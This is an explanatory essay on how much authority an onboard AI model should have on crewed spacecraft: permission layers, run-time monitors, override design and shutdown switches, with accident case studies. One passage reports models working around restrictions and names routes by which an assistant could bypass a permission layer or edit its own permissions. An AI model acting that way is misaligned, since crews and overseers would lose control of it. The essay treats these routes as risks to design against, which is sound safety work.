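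Lopez-Francos and colleagues built a prototype that ran on one small computer, with a tabletop robot to talk to the crew and a mobile robot in place of the flying one. The spacecraft data and the ammonia readings were simulated. They describe one complete run, from the alarm to the reset. In that run, the permission checks ruled out sending a person in to look, and the log recorded each request and approval.

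That run shows that the parts can work together. The researchers did not measure diagnostic accuracy, workload or trust, so the run doesn't show that the assistant would help a crew reach the right diagnosis more often or faster. They also left tests with missing, late or conflicting evidence for later. Those tests are very important here because a failing data unit is likely to produce such evidence.

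### Keeping a complex controller within limits

Engineers already had a method, called run-time assurance, for using software that is too complex to verify fully. A simple, verified program monitors the complex one while it runs and steps in before it breaks a limit. *GURU* (2026), a design for AI agents in engineering and operations, traces the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, to a 2001 paper by Sha. Simplex combines a high-performing controller that nobody has fully verified, a simpler verified backup, and a switch between them.

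The switch has to act well before anything goes wrong. Suppose a cargo ship is approaching a station at speed *v* from a distance *d*, and its thrusters can slow it by at most *a*. It can stop in time only if

*v*² / 2*a* ≤ *d*

If the thrusters can slow the ship by 0.01 metres per second every second and the station is 50 metres away, the ship must be moving at no more than 1 metre per second to stop in time. The monitor allows any thruster command from the complex controller that leaves the ship able to stop before it reaches the station. If the next command would not, the backup takes over and brakes. The monitor has to check this in advance, because detecting a collision after it happened would be too late to prevent it.

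Hobbs and colleagues applied the method to simulated satellites that fly around another spacecraft to inspect it. A neural network, trained by trial and error, proposes each movement. The monitor either passes it on or changes it to keep the satellite within 14 limits, which cover its motion, power, temperature and position relative to other objects. A human operator can adjust the limits.

Their experiments also showed that networks trained with the monitor running came to depend on it in risky situations, unless the training penalised them each time it stepped in. An onboard assistant could similarly come to rely on the permission layer to catch its bad proposals. The crew and ground support should therefore see how often the layer refuses a request, since an increase would be an early warning of this.

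In run-time assurance, monitors that correct commands continuously can make the controls flicker back and forth. Simplex's backup can rescue the machine only from certain conditions, so the monitor may have to keep the complex controller well within the limits of what the machine could tolerate. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) try to give a mobile robot's complex controller more room by choosing among several backups. Their system stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

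The ammonia assistant also puts a simple checker between a complex program and the machine, but its commands are harder to check. Engineers can write a speed limit as an inequality, but they can't do that for "reset this data unit", which is a good idea only if the diagnosis is right. The permission layer can confirm that the command is on the list and that the crew is out of the module, but it can't verify that the unit is really at fault. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which deals with AI agents that change cloud computing systems, similarly distinguishes between formal limits, which software can enforce strictly, and judgements about whether a proposed change makes sense, which remain probabilistic. A spacecraft would need strict limits wherever numbers can express them, and a person's judgement for much of the rest.

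Any monitor also depends on its sensors. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a study of radio networks, examines whether a monitor can determine when to switch if someone has corrupted its measurements. A broken data unit can have the same effect without an attack, as happened on the station in 2015. That unit happened to fail in the cautious direction. Had it reported clean air during a real leak, software relying on it alone would have left the vents open. A second sensor on a separate data unit might have helped in that case, but verifying the monitor's code would not have.

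### Why the limits belong outside the model

Instructing the language model never to change life support without asking would be simpler and would probably work most of the time, but a model may work around the instruction. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's Claude models worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. None involved a spacecraft, and they don't show how often a model would do this. Still, a failing pump, an urgent task and a crew that isn't answering would give a model plenty of opportunity to do so.

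Moving a limit into separate software is not enough, since some of the restrictions in those cases were already technical barriers outside the model. The permission layer has to control every route to the hardware. If the assistant can also reach a valve through a maintenance connection, or write a script for another computer to run, it can bypass the layer. The assistant must also be unable to edit its own permissions.

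People can check a permission table far more thoroughly than they can check a language model. A table covering 200 commands under six operating conditions has 1,200 entries, and a team could review all of them before launch, but it couldn't review the model's answer to every conversation it might have. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues more generally that testing before deployment can't cover everything a learned system will encounter, and recommends also enforcing limits while the system runs.

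The last check before a command reaches a valve should be something much simpler than a second language model. A second model could catch some bad reasoning, but if it is similar to the first, it may make the same mistake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that backup copies are vulnerable to shared design faults, which are common in learned components. According to *GURU*, nuclear engineers have the same worry about identical copies of ordinary software, and their established defence is to use different designs.

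The main objection to fixed limits is that they cover only situations someone foresaw. Fixing the jammed valve in Cooling Loop A required improvisation, and on a Mars ship a strict list might block the one action that would save the cooling system. But the limits apply only when the assistant acts alone. An astronaut can approve an action that isn't on the list or do it by hand. How the crew overrides the assistant is a separate design problem. This works only if an astronaut is awake, is paying attention and has time to assess the problem.

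### When nobody is free to approve

Lopez-Francos and colleagues require the crew's approval for consequential actions when a crew is aboard. On an empty ship, they let software take reversible actions that someone has authorised in advance. The approval rule would still apply if a crew of four were all asleep, so the assistant would have to wait for one of them to wake up before taking any consequential action other than safing.

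It would make more sense to base the assistant's authority on whether anyone in the crew can answer in time, as the deadline rule does for the ground. If an astronaut needs ten minutes to wake up, understand the problem and decide, but a pump will be ruined in six, the assistant should have authority to protect the pump while waking someone.

The list of safe actions also has to change while the crew sleeps. Stopping the fans does little harm to people who are awake and about to leave, but in weightlessness, exhaled carbon dioxide can collect around a sleeper's head if no fan moves the air. Closing the vents could also leave someone asleep in the module with the leak. Safing therefore has to include an alarm loud enough to wake everyone, as well as closing the vents.

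A crew that is awake may also be unable to answer. In the Mars version of the Cooling Loop A failure, four people face more than 30 alarms in half an hour, and a request for approval could easily go unread. In the ammonia design, the crew can accept, change, decline or defer a proposal, but they may also not respond. Designers need to decide in advance how the assistant should treat silence for each action. For a protective step that is easy to undo, the assistant could start a countdown and go ahead unless someone cancels, an option Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens include in their scale of automation. For anything riskier, the assistant should treat silence as a refusal.

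The commander could also temporarily give the assistant more authority before a busy period. For the next two hours, say, it could move equipment on a named list to backup cooling without asking. The permission should expire automatically, because a tired crew may forget to withdraw it.

Both arrangements depend on knowing which actions are easy to undo, and that can change within minutes. A crew can stop a cooling pump and restart it soon afterwards with no harm done, but if a water line freezes in the meantime, restarting the pump won't repair it. Let *r* be the time before the damage becomes permanent, *n* the time someone needs to notice and decide, and *u* the time it takes to undo the action. The action is reversible in practice only if

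*n* + *u* < *r*

Suppose the line freezes ten minutes after the pump stops, and restarting the pump takes two minutes. An astronaut who is awake and needs three minutes to notice and decide can restart it with five minutes to spare, but one who is asleep and needs 12 minutes will be too late. The permission layer would have to let the assistant stop the pump in the afternoon but not at night, unless leaving it running was more dangerous.

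The assistant could undo some actions itself when time is running out, but only where undoing them is safe. For example, it should not reopen the vents after a suspected leak just because nobody has replied.

Small reversible actions can also cause harm in combination. Ten switches to backup equipment might each be harmless but together drain the battery. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a check that could help. Before a vehicle carries out a command, the software tests whether the vehicle could still complete the rest of its mission with its remaining budget. On a spacecraft, the budget would include oxygen, power and propellant.

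### Approval by habit

Asking the crew to approve everything would also be unsafe. An assistant that made 20 requests a day would make nearly 22,000 in three years. If one in a thousand was wrong, the crew would face about 22 bad requests, typically with hundreds of good ones in between. After that many good requests, many people would press "approve" without reading. The log would record a human decision each time, even though nobody had considered the request, and the person who pressed the button would still be responsible for the result.

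Anderson's respondents wanted AI to work under human supervision. Requiring confirmation for every action could weaken that supervision, because the crew would stop checking the requests. Letting the assistant take harmless actions without asking, such as fetching data or running routine tests, would make the remaining requests rare enough for the crew to notice.

Important approvals can also require something the crew can't provide out of habit, such as a reading from an instrument the assistant doesn't control. In the scenario by Lopez-Francos and colleagues, the crew needs a separate measurement of the air before reopening the module. The station's crew took the same precaution in 2015, when they went in wearing masks and tested the air even though the ground had already traced the alarm to the data unit.

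## Who decides when crew and machine disagree

An override happens when one party cancels or replaces what another is already doing, and both keep operating. Withholding approval, by contrast, stops an action before it starts. The crew overrides the assistant when an astronaut reopens a valve that the assistant has just closed. Software overrides the crew when it rejects an astronaut's command, weakens it or does something else instead. Hardly anyone objects to the mildest cases of software overriding the crew, such as a hatch that won't unlock while there is vacuum on the other side.

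An override, unlike a shutdown, leaves the machine running. Manual control means only that a person operates the equipment directly. An astronaut who docks a ship by hand as planned is using manual control but is not overriding the machine.

### What NASA requires

NASA's rules on who decides when crew and machine disagree are part of its human-rating requirements, which a spacecraft must meet before the agency will fly people in it. These requirements come from a procedure, NPR 8705.2, now in revision C, whose expiry date NASA's list of directives shows as 10 July 2025. In December 2023 NASA moved the technical requirements, unchanged, to a separate standard, NASA-STD-8719.29.

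In that standard, NASA (2023) requires that a crew can manually override high-level automation, including automatic aborts, unless switching to manual control would cause a catastrophe. The crew must also be able to steer the ship by hand along any path the control system can produce, not just choose from a menu of the computer's suggestions. The most robust design gives them a separate control system that bypasses the faulty one. NASA makes an exception for roughly the first 30 kilometres of a launch, where the safe path is so narrow that a pilot could only follow the computer's guidance.

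A second standard, NASA-STD-3001, covers human factors. In revision F of its second volume, NASA (2026) requires automated and robotic systems to let a person override them and shut them down safely. If a system asks a person to take over and nobody does, it must keep operating safely. A spacecraft must meet all of these requirements to be human-rated.

The same chapter requires that people stay in ultimate control of the vehicle "at all times", except where harm would come too fast for anyone to step in. During a launch, for example, the spacecraft must start an abort by itself when it detects that the rocket is about to fail, although the crew and the ground can start one too. Together, these rules give the crew the final decision whenever they have time to make it and doing so would not kill them. Designers have to work out whether those conditions hold for each function.

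NASA also expects crews to make mistakes, so it requires a spacecraft to withstand at least one inadvertent action by an operator without a catastrophe, even when one of its systems has already failed. Software that questions or blocks a dangerous command is one way to meet this requirement, so NASA's rules allow the software to override the crew as well as the crew to override the software.

### The argument for the crew

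Many engineers and astronauts would go further than NASA and give the crew the last word in every case. They point out that designers can't foresee every fault, so automation will sometimes fail in ways nobody prepared for. NASA accepts this much, and acknowledges that it is very difficult to prove that complex software will never behave dangerously. Supporters of crew authority also claim that people on board will notice such a failure, because they have other instruments, windows and a general understanding of what is going on, and that they can then take over competently.

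There is also a moral argument that the people who will die if the decision is wrong should make it. This is a good reason to let a crew refuse a risky plan, but a weaker one for letting a confused astronaut open a valve that endangers the other three.

Even if every step of the practical argument is true, a crew with the last word can still overrule a machine that is right. Whether the rule saves lives overall depends on how often each side is wrong when they disagree and how serious those mistakes are, and nobody has those numbers for a Mars ship. Accidents do show what happens to each step of the argument in an emergency.

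### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 315 people on board. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011) gives the official account. One of the aircraft's three air data inertial reference units, which supply measurements such as airspeed and altitude, began sending false values mixed with true ones. The autopilot disconnected and the captain took manual control. Two minutes later, the nose suddenly dropped. The captain immediately pulled back on his sidestick, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds.

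The dive threw almost everyone without a fastened seat belt against the ceiling and injured at least 119 people, 12 of them seriously. Less than three minutes later the nose dropped again, less sharply, and the aircraft again did not respond to the captain's stick for at least two seconds.

An A330 pilot's stick sends signals to flight computers and has no mechanical link to the tail. The computers move the control surfaces and normally keep the aircraft within safe limits. One limit is on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls, so the computers lower the nose to reduce it. The computers compared the angles reported by three units and normally used the average of units 1 and 2. If either of those two readings suddenly differed from the others, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This worked very well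 unless a second false spike came 1.2 seconds after the first. The false value then got through, and the computers lowered the nose to prevent a stall that was not happening.

The accident strongly supports the claim that automation fails in unforeseen ways. Airbus had put the design through peer review, a safety assessment, testing and simulation, but none had revealed the weakness. The weakness caused a dive only once in more than 28 million flight hours. After three years, investigators still could not establish exactly why the unit had labelled the value of one measurement as another.

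The pilots saw something the software missed. The airspeed and altitude on the captain's display were jumping about, while the first officer's display and the standby instruments were steady. The captain concluded that his display was wrong and flew by the others.

The pilots could not tell what was wrong with the flight controls. The warning screen reported a fault in the half of the unit that senses motion, but none in the half that measures the air. The crew followed the instructions on the screen and switched the captain's display to another unit. The faulty unit kept sending data to the flight computers, and the second dive followed. Contradictory stall and overspeed warnings kept sounding until the aircraft landed, and the pilots could not silence them.

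The crew knew that they were not stalling, but for two seconds they could not override the protective software. Airbus corrected the calculation and kept the protection. The incident is a good argument for a control path that bypasses the software, but a much weaker one for removing the software, since pilots would then have to avoid every real stall without its help.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX crashes of October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people, although the pilots of both planes had a way to overrule the machine. A program called MCAS lowered the nose whenever a single angle-of-attack sensor gave a high reading. Indonesian investigators found that this sensor read about 21 degrees too high on Lion Air Flight 610. The captain interrupted MCAS more than 20 times with a switch under his thumb, but each time it could start again five seconds after he let go.

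The crew of Flight 610 could have stopped MCAS for good with two cutout switches between the pilots. Another crew had used them the day before and landed the same aircraft safely. But the crew of Flight 610 had never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. The pilots of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 did use the switches, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the handwheel that should have let them raise the nose again.

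The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly within seconds. Boeing had tested that response in a simulator, but without the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off. A designer who counts on the crew to override an onboard assistant could easily make the same mistake by testing the override when nothing else is going wrong and the crew knows what is coming.

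### The collision on Mir

The claim that a crew can take over competently had already proved false in orbit. Progress cargo ships normally docked with the Russian space station Mir automatically, guided by a radar system called Kurs. A backup system called Toru let a cosmonaut on the station steer the ship remotely, using hand controllers and a television picture from a camera on the ship's nose. *Collision in Space*, an analysis from NASA's Ames Research Center, says Toru became important because Kurs came from Ukraine, and Russia faced a 400 per cent price increase after the Soviet Union broke up. Ground controllers wanted to know whether cosmonauts could use Toru to dock a ship from much farther away. Until then, cosmonauts had taken over within 200 metres of the station, and the flight rules required them to abandon a docking if the radar failed at more than one kilometre.

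The first long-range trial, in March 1997, nearly ended in a collision. The commander, Vasily Tsibliyev, was to take control at eight kilometres, but no picture appeared on his screen. He broke off the approach and steered the ship clear with the help of crewmates looking out of the windows. They guessed that the ship missed by 30 to 200 metres. Radar interference might have caused the missing picture, so the controllers had the radar switched off for the second trial. That also left Tsibliyev without any measurement of distance and speed.

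On 25 June he took over at a range of six kilometres. The ship was supposed to approach at 5.0 metres per second, but it was already moving at about 6.5. At that speed it would cover the distance in about 15 minutes instead of 20.

Tsibliyev had to judge the ship's speed from how quickly Mir grew on a blurred screen, against a background of moving clouds. Even with a good picture, people can at best detect changes in speed of about 5 per cent. The crew could not see the ship from a window when they needed to measure its distance with a laser. Turning the ship to keep Mir in view shifted the picture much as sideways drift would, and the thrusters that turned the ship could also push it forward. Controllers had asked Tsibliyev to save fuel for a later inspection flight, which gave him a reason not to brake.

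He realised that the ship was approaching too fast when it was about 250 metres away, with about a minute left. He braked continuously and tried to steer it past the station, but it struck the Spektr module at about three metres per second and punctured the hull. The three men had about 28 minutes before falling pressure would have forced them to leave Mir. The flight engineer, Aleksandr Lazutkin, had seen where the ship hit, so they knew which module to seal. They cut and disconnected the cables that ran through its hatch and closed the hatch after 11 minutes.

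If the ship slowed steadily over the last 250 metres, took 60 seconds and hit at 3 metres per second, it must have been moving at about 5.3 metres per second when braking began and slowed by about 0.04 metres per second every second. At that rate it needed *v*² / 2*a*, or about 360 metres, to stop. By these figures, Tsibliyev therefore braked about 20 seconds too late, or perhaps half a minute, since the figures are rounded. He had been in control for about a quarter of an hour, and nothing on his screen showed when he had to start braking.

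He had been a military jet pilot, and colleagues considered him one of the best Toru operators. But Mir had no simulator, and he had last practised four months earlier, before launch. He also had little recent training for this kind of approach, which aimed at a point a kilometre behind the station instead of at the station.

Over those four exhausting months, the crew had been through a fire, coolant leaks, five days of tropical heat in parts of the station and several losses of power. Tsibliyev had been given two days off and had slept badly for the past two weeks. The cosmonauts' pay depended on completing their planned tasks, so after the failed docking in March, Tsibliyev had a financial reason to make the next one work. Mistakes caused by tiredness could also cost him money.

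In later simulations, NASA found that many other manoeuvres in the last minute would have avoided the collision, and in many cases doing nothing would have too. In Russia, other cosmonauts tried a similar approach in a simulator, and some missed the docking port or hit the station. The only one who braked successfully had partly ignored the instructions. The Russian tests may have been too hard, because many of them put the ship's centre of mass much farther from its normal position than it had been in June.

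Energia, the company that owned Mir and ran it day to day, blamed the crew. Tsibliyev, the commander, rejected that after he landed in August and said Russian officials were looking for scapegoats. On the evidence, he had the better case. His steering in the last minute did contribute to the crash, but the ship was already moving too fast before he touched the controls, and the people who planned the test had removed the instrument that would have shown him this.

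The ground had ordered the automatic system, Kurs, turned off, so Tsibliyev was not disagreeing with a machine, and the collision can't show that he should have trusted Kurs more. It does show that an expert can fail at a task he has mastered when he is tired, out of practice and short of information. Earlier Toru dockings from within 200 metres had worked, and so did the manual flying on Starliner in 2024, which had live help from the ground. A Mars crew taking over from an assistant might well be in a situation closer to Tsibliyev's.

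### A system that overrules the pilot

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they black out in a hard turn, lose track of which way is up, or concentrate on a target for too long. The US Air Force had 34 such accidents with the F-16 between 1992 and 2004, which killed 24 people, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 per cent of all F-16 pilot deaths to this kind of crash.

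The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control from the pilot to stop the aircraft hitting the ground. The software gets the aircraft's position from GPS, predicts its path and compares that path with a digital terrain map. If they are about to intersect, it steers the aircraft away. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* explains that the system does this only at the last instant. Air Combat Command states a matching design rule that the system should activate only when needed to avoid a collision. The pilot can override the manoeuvre and gets control back afterwards.

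The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 saves and 13 pilots. Neither page is dated, so the totals may come from different times. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes the unconscious pilot's rescue as the fourth confirmed save.

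Both organisations helped develop the system, and a count of saves leaves out any times it pulled up for no reason. The count is still better evidence than most claims about prevented accidents, because the system waits until the last instant, which leaves little doubt about what would have happened if it had not acted.

The A330's stall protection works on a similar principle, and it injured 119 people. One difference is that a mistake by Auto GCAS causes a needless climb, which usually does less harm than a needless dive. Auto GCAS also checks its prediction against a terrain map, and at 37,000 feet there is no terrain to hit. The A330's computers acted on a bad number that no other data supported. Auto GCAS would still make mistakes if its position or map were wrong, so the pilot needs a way to cancel it.

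Few disagreements on a Mars ship would be as clear-cut as an impending crash into the ground, which is always bad and which software can predict with simple geometry. When an astronaut and an assistant disagree about which of two pumps is failing, either could be right, and it may take an hour to find out who was. The record of Auto GCAS supports letting a machine overrule people for a short list of dangers that are this clear and predictable, but it doesn't support giving the machine a general power to correct the crew.

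### What makes an override usable

NASA can require an override control, but it only helps a person who knows it is needed, has practised using it and still has time to use it. The Qantas pilots were skilled but lacked information and, for two seconds, control. The Lion Air pilots had a switch and several minutes but did not know what was causing the problem, and Tsibliyev had almost none of these advantages.

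Some of the crew's information must bypass the assistant. If the assistant says cabin pressure is normal, the crew should be able to read a gauge wired directly to its own sensor. They also need to know what an override will disconnect. On Flight 72, a switch changed what the captain saw but had no effect on the flight computers. A display could list the equipment the assistant will still control and the sensors it will still use after an override.

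An override should also last. MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot released the switch, so the pilot had to keep overriding it. If an astronaut closes a valve against the assistant's advice, the assistant can repeat its objection, but the valve should stay closed until a person opens it or a new danger meets one of the few conditions that allow the assistant to overrule the crew.

Practice is harder to provide. Tsibliyev had gone four months without a training session, and a Mars crew flying home could be more than two years from its last full training on Earth. NASA warns that higher levels of automation can reduce workload and errors but also weaken people's skills and their sense of what is happening. An onboard simulator would help, as long as someone updates it when the ship changes. The crew could also run some systems by hand for a day every few weeks. This takes working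 time and carries a small risk, so it makes most sense for tasks the crew would have to take over quickly.

The time limit depends on how hard the override is for the crew. Cancelling an action takes less skill than replacing it. To save the docking, Tsibliyev had to estimate speed, distance and drift and combine two kinds of thrust. Pressing a single button to send the ship away on a pre-calculated path would have been much easier. NASA now requires something similar when an uncrewed ship approaches a crewed one in space. The crew must be able to monitor the approaching ship's path and at least command it to hold, continue or break away.

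An assistant that runs life support could have a similar command that returns the equipment to its last stable configuration and keeps it there while the crew decides what to do. But a lander halfway to the surface can't stop and wait, and the last stable configuration may include the part that has just failed. Engineers would have to find a safe state for each stage of the mission, and some stages may not have one.

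The crew may also need to act when the assistant does nothing. NASA requires that crews be able to trigger automatic emergency responses by hand without using the displays, for example with a fixed button on a panel. An astronaut who smells smoke can then start the fire response even if the software reports clean air.

### When a machine may overrule an impaired crew

People on a damaged ship may lose their judgement before they lose consciousness. Too little oxygen can make someone slow, clumsy and quite sure that nothing is wrong. The crew of Mir would have had to leave if the pressure fell to 550 millimetres of mercury, about the pressure at an altitude of 3,000 metres, because significant physical and mental changes become a concern at that level. Someone impaired this way would struggle to judge whether the assistant is mistaken.

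A faulty machine may be unable to distinguish a crew that disagrees with it from one that is confused. The A330's computers held the nose down while an alert captain tried to raise it. An assistant should therefore never treat disagreement as a sign of impairment. Letting a language model judge an astronaut's state from tone of voice or choice of words would also be unwise, since stress, a head cold or a joke could mislead it.

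Physical measurements are a better basis for overriding an astronaut than the software's guess about what the astronaut is thinking. Suppose two pressure sensors of different design both read below the limit, and nobody has answered a simple challenge, such as typing in a number from the screen. The machine would have evidence of danger and of a crew that may be unable to respond. It could refuse a command to open another valve to space, or start the flow of emergency oxygen even if an astronaut had switched it off.

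If the danger would strike before anyone could answer the challenge, the machine can't wait. Like Auto GCAS, it should act only against one specific danger, as late as it safely can, with an action that engineers approved in advance, and then return control.

The crew must still be able to cancel the machine's actions, or they couldn't stop one triggered by a bad sensor. But an impaired astronaut could also cancel a correct action. For slow dangers, the ship could require a second crew member to confirm the cancellation, or ask the astronaut to enter a reading from an independent gauge. Someone with too little oxygen may fail to do this, which would be a possible sign of impairment. For fast dangers, such as another ship approaching, a second step could take all the available time. One deliberate movement should be enough to cancel in those cases, even though a confused person will occasionally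 cancel a correct action.

If overruling the machine requires two people, its decision would stand whenever only one astronaut is awake, even though nobody intended that. The gauge reading is a better basis for deciding in that case. Designers should also assume that some readings will be wrong just when the crew is struggling, because a fire or a collision can both damage sensors and injure people.

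### When an order from Earth arrives late

If people can overrule the machine, it still has to be settled whether the crew or controllers on Earth have the final say. In its human-rating standard, NASA counts anyone who commands the ship during the mission as an operator, including controllers on Earth. It also requires that the ship be able to keep its crew alive without help from Earth, and that people be able to control it remotely where this would prevent a catastrophe. On the space station, the crew and the ground can resolve a conflict by talking, but signals take minutes to reach Mars, so an order that made sense when it was sent may be out of date when the crew receives it.

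Suppose the one-way delay is 20 minutes and Houston sends an order to restart a pump. Even if Houston responds instantly to the latest data from the crew, that data will be 40 minutes old when the order arrives. If an astronaut opened the pump's casing during those 40 minutes, Houston could not have known, and restarting the pump might sever a finger.

The assistant should therefore never carry out such an order over the crew's objection just because it comes from mission control. It should hold the order, compare the ship's current state with what Houston saw, and show the crew what has changed. In the example, it would report that the casing is open and someone is working there.

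The ground can still be right about the pump. Engineers in Houston have manufacturing records and test results that the crew lacks, and a fact about how a valve was made is as true after 40 minutes as it was before. How much the delay matters depends on what the message contains:

| What the ground sends | What a delay does to it | Who should have the last word |
|---|---|---|
| An order that depends on the ship's present state, such as restarting a pump | It can be wrong by the time it arrives | The crew |
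| A lasting fact, such as a flaw in a batch of valves | Very little | The crew, who should have a stated reason for acting against it |
| A change to long-term plans, such as a later landing date | Little, if nothing urgent has happened since | The ground, unless the crew sees an immediate danger |
| A protective order when nobody on board is responding | It may no longer fit the ship | The ground, if onboard checks confirm that its conditions still hold |

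Crews should treat an order to stop differently from an order to act. If Houston tells the crew to stop a pump and the ship can do without it for an hour, the crew loses little by stopping it and then asking why. If stopping it would freeze a line within ten minutes, they have to decide for themselves. Under the deadline rule, when there is time for another exchange, they can put the equipment in a protected state, send their objection with the latest readings and wait.

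Even quick contact with experts may not settle the matter. The crew of Flight 72 called their airline's maintenance centre in Sydney by satellite phone at 04:56 UTC. The engineers there, who had access to the aircraft's fault messages, found that the first data unit seemed to be common to the faults, but other information conflicted with that. They later suggested that the crew switch off one of the flight computers, at their discretion. The pilots discussed it and did so at 05:20, but the warnings continued. If messages had taken 20 minutes each way, the first answer would have arrived at 05:36, four minutes after the plane landed.

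Sydney left the decision to the pilots, who were free to say no. Tsibliyev had less freedom to refuse. Controllers in Moscow planned the test and chose to repeat it after the near miss. *Collision in Space* cites the cosmonauts' subordinate position as one reason they accepted long hours and lost sleep beforehand. Software can hold a bad order until someone has read it, but a commander who would lose a bonus by refusing may still carry out the order. Before a crew leaves for Mars, the agency should put in writing which orders the commander may decline and ensure that the crew loses no pay for declining one.

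## Turning off a system the crew depends on

An astronaut can override a single bad command, but if an assistant keeps issuing them, the crew has to stop the assistant itself. Shutdown means stopping the assistant, or any other machine, altogether. On a ship whose air and power depend partly on the assistant, that is risky, and a smaller step will often do:

| What the crew does | What stops | What keeps going |
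|---|---|---|
| Disengages one function | The assistant's control of, say, the cooling pumps | Everything else the assistant does |
| Falls back to a simpler system | The assistant's control of the pumps | The pumps, under a basic controller with fixed settings |
| Isolates the assistant from its controls | Every command from the assistant to the ship's equipment | Its monitoring, diagnosis and advice |
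| Shuts the assistant down | The assistant and every program it has started | Whatever equipment can run without it |

Isolating the assistant, so that it can advise but not act, makes sense when the crew no longer trusts it with control but still wants help with 30 alarms. Isolation does not prevent bad advice, which can still mislead the crew.

Shutdown is also hard to define. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues imagine an AI system that is told to stop while it is putting up a building. Letting go of the heavy machinery at once may endanger people nearby, but taking down what it has built first would keep parts of the system running for hours or days. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as quoted in *The Law of Stop* (2026), requires that people can halt a high-risk system "in a safe state". On a spacecraft, engineers would have to work out the safe state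 for each piece of equipment. A robot arm should stop with its brakes on, but a cabin fan should normally keep turning.

### The Nauka incident

On 29 July 2021, a Russian laboratory module called Nauka docked with the International Space Station. About three hours later, as two cosmonauts prepared to open its hatch, the module's thrusters started firing. The Russian space agency blamed a brief software failure that had triggered a command to back away from the station, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Russia Blames Software Error For Nauka Misfire That Changed ISS Attitude* (2021). Because Nauka was firmly attached, its thrusters turned the whole station.

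Zebulon Scoville, the NASA flight director on duty, had just taken over from a colleague. He told the New York Times, in an interview that the NZ Herald republished, that the alarm came at 12:34 Eastern time. He suspected a false reading until he saw the thrusters firing on video. NASA's *Space Station Stable After Earlier Unplanned MLM Thruster Firing* (2021), posted the same day, says that controllers noticed the firing at 12:45. The trouble probably started at 12:34, since Astronomy's *International Space Station saved from out-of-control spin* (2021) also says the station began drifting then. It reports that mission control declared at 12:42 that it had lost control of the station's orientation.

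Nobody could turn the thrusters off. The astronauts could see them firing but had no switch. Nauka took direct commands only from ground stations in Russia, and the space station would not pass over those for about 70 minutes. Scoville explained on Twitter that controllers had not yet set up a way to command Nauka through the space station because it had just docked.

The crew and controllers could only limit the effects. The gyroscopes that normally hold the station steady were too weak, so thrusters on Zvezda, the module next to Nauka, fired against the turn. Accounts differ on whether the station's software, Moscow or the crew started them. Nauka had better leverage than Zvezda, so controllers also fired the thrusters of a docked Progress cargo ship. Houston locked the solar arrays in place, and the astronauts locked the radiators. The station lost contact with the ground twice, for four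 minutes and then for seven.

The station turned about 540 degrees, then 180 degrees back to its normal orientation. NASA first reported a turn of only 45 degrees, which EarthSky's *The Nauka module mishap that sent ISS tumbling* traces to an estimate from the first few minutes. The station's top speed was 0.56 degrees per second, too slow for the crew to feel. NASA said the astronauts were never in danger, and they had a capsule to escape in. But the rotation strained the structure and pointed the antennas the wrong way.

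The thrusters stopped after about 15 minutes, and Scoville said he did not know why. Gorman and Ivanova (2021) report in *International Space Station thrown out of control by misfire of Russian module* that, according to NASA, the engines were "ultimately switched off". But if the next pass was 70 minutes away, no command could have reached Nauka before about 1:44, and the station was back under control at 1:29. Astronomy and Smithsonian Magazine both report that the module ran out of propellant, which fits the timing much better. Bartels (2021) reports in *Russia's Nauka module briefly tilts space station with unplanned thruster fire* that controllers sent a command to prevent another firing, but not until the station was over Russia.

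The firing therefore ended by luck. With more propellant on board, the other thrusters might have had to counteract Nauka's for over an hour. A crew at Mars could not wait for Earth to send a stop command, so the ship needs its own way to stop every machine that could endanger it.

The crew must be able to stop an assistant without relying on its software. A typed "stop" command works only while the software is still reading its input and acting on it. A switch that cuts the assistant's power, or disconnects it from the valves and pumps, works even when the software has frozen. The switch should also be ready before the assistant can do any harm. The Nauka module spent three hours attached to the International Space Station with live thrusters that no one on board could stop.

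### Building a separate way to stop

The European Space Agency had already built a ship with such a switch. Its Automated Transfer Vehicle (ATV) carried cargo to the station from 2008 and docked by itself. The main computer ran about half a million lines of code. A second computer monitored the approach with only 15,000 lines, few enough for engineers to test exhaustively. ESA's *New state of the art software will safeguard ATV rendezvous* (2006) describes this second computer as almost "a satellite inside a satellite". It had its own batteries, sensors and thrusters, and shared only propellant with the main system.

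If the ship endangered the station, the second computer cut off the main one, backed the ship away and turned it towards the Sun so that its solar panels kept working. The ground could trigger the same sequence, and so could the crew, using a red Abort button that ESA placed beside milder commands to hold, retreat or escape. Abort combined isolation with fallback by transferring control from the ship's complex software to a simple program with one safe routine.

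ESA tested this in space before the first ATV approached the station. In March 2008, engineers sent the abort command while the ship was more than 10,000 miles behind the station, Spaceflight Now reported. The normal control system shut down and the backup computer took over, a result ESA announced in *Jules Verne demonstrates flawless Collision Avoidance Manoeuvre* (2008).

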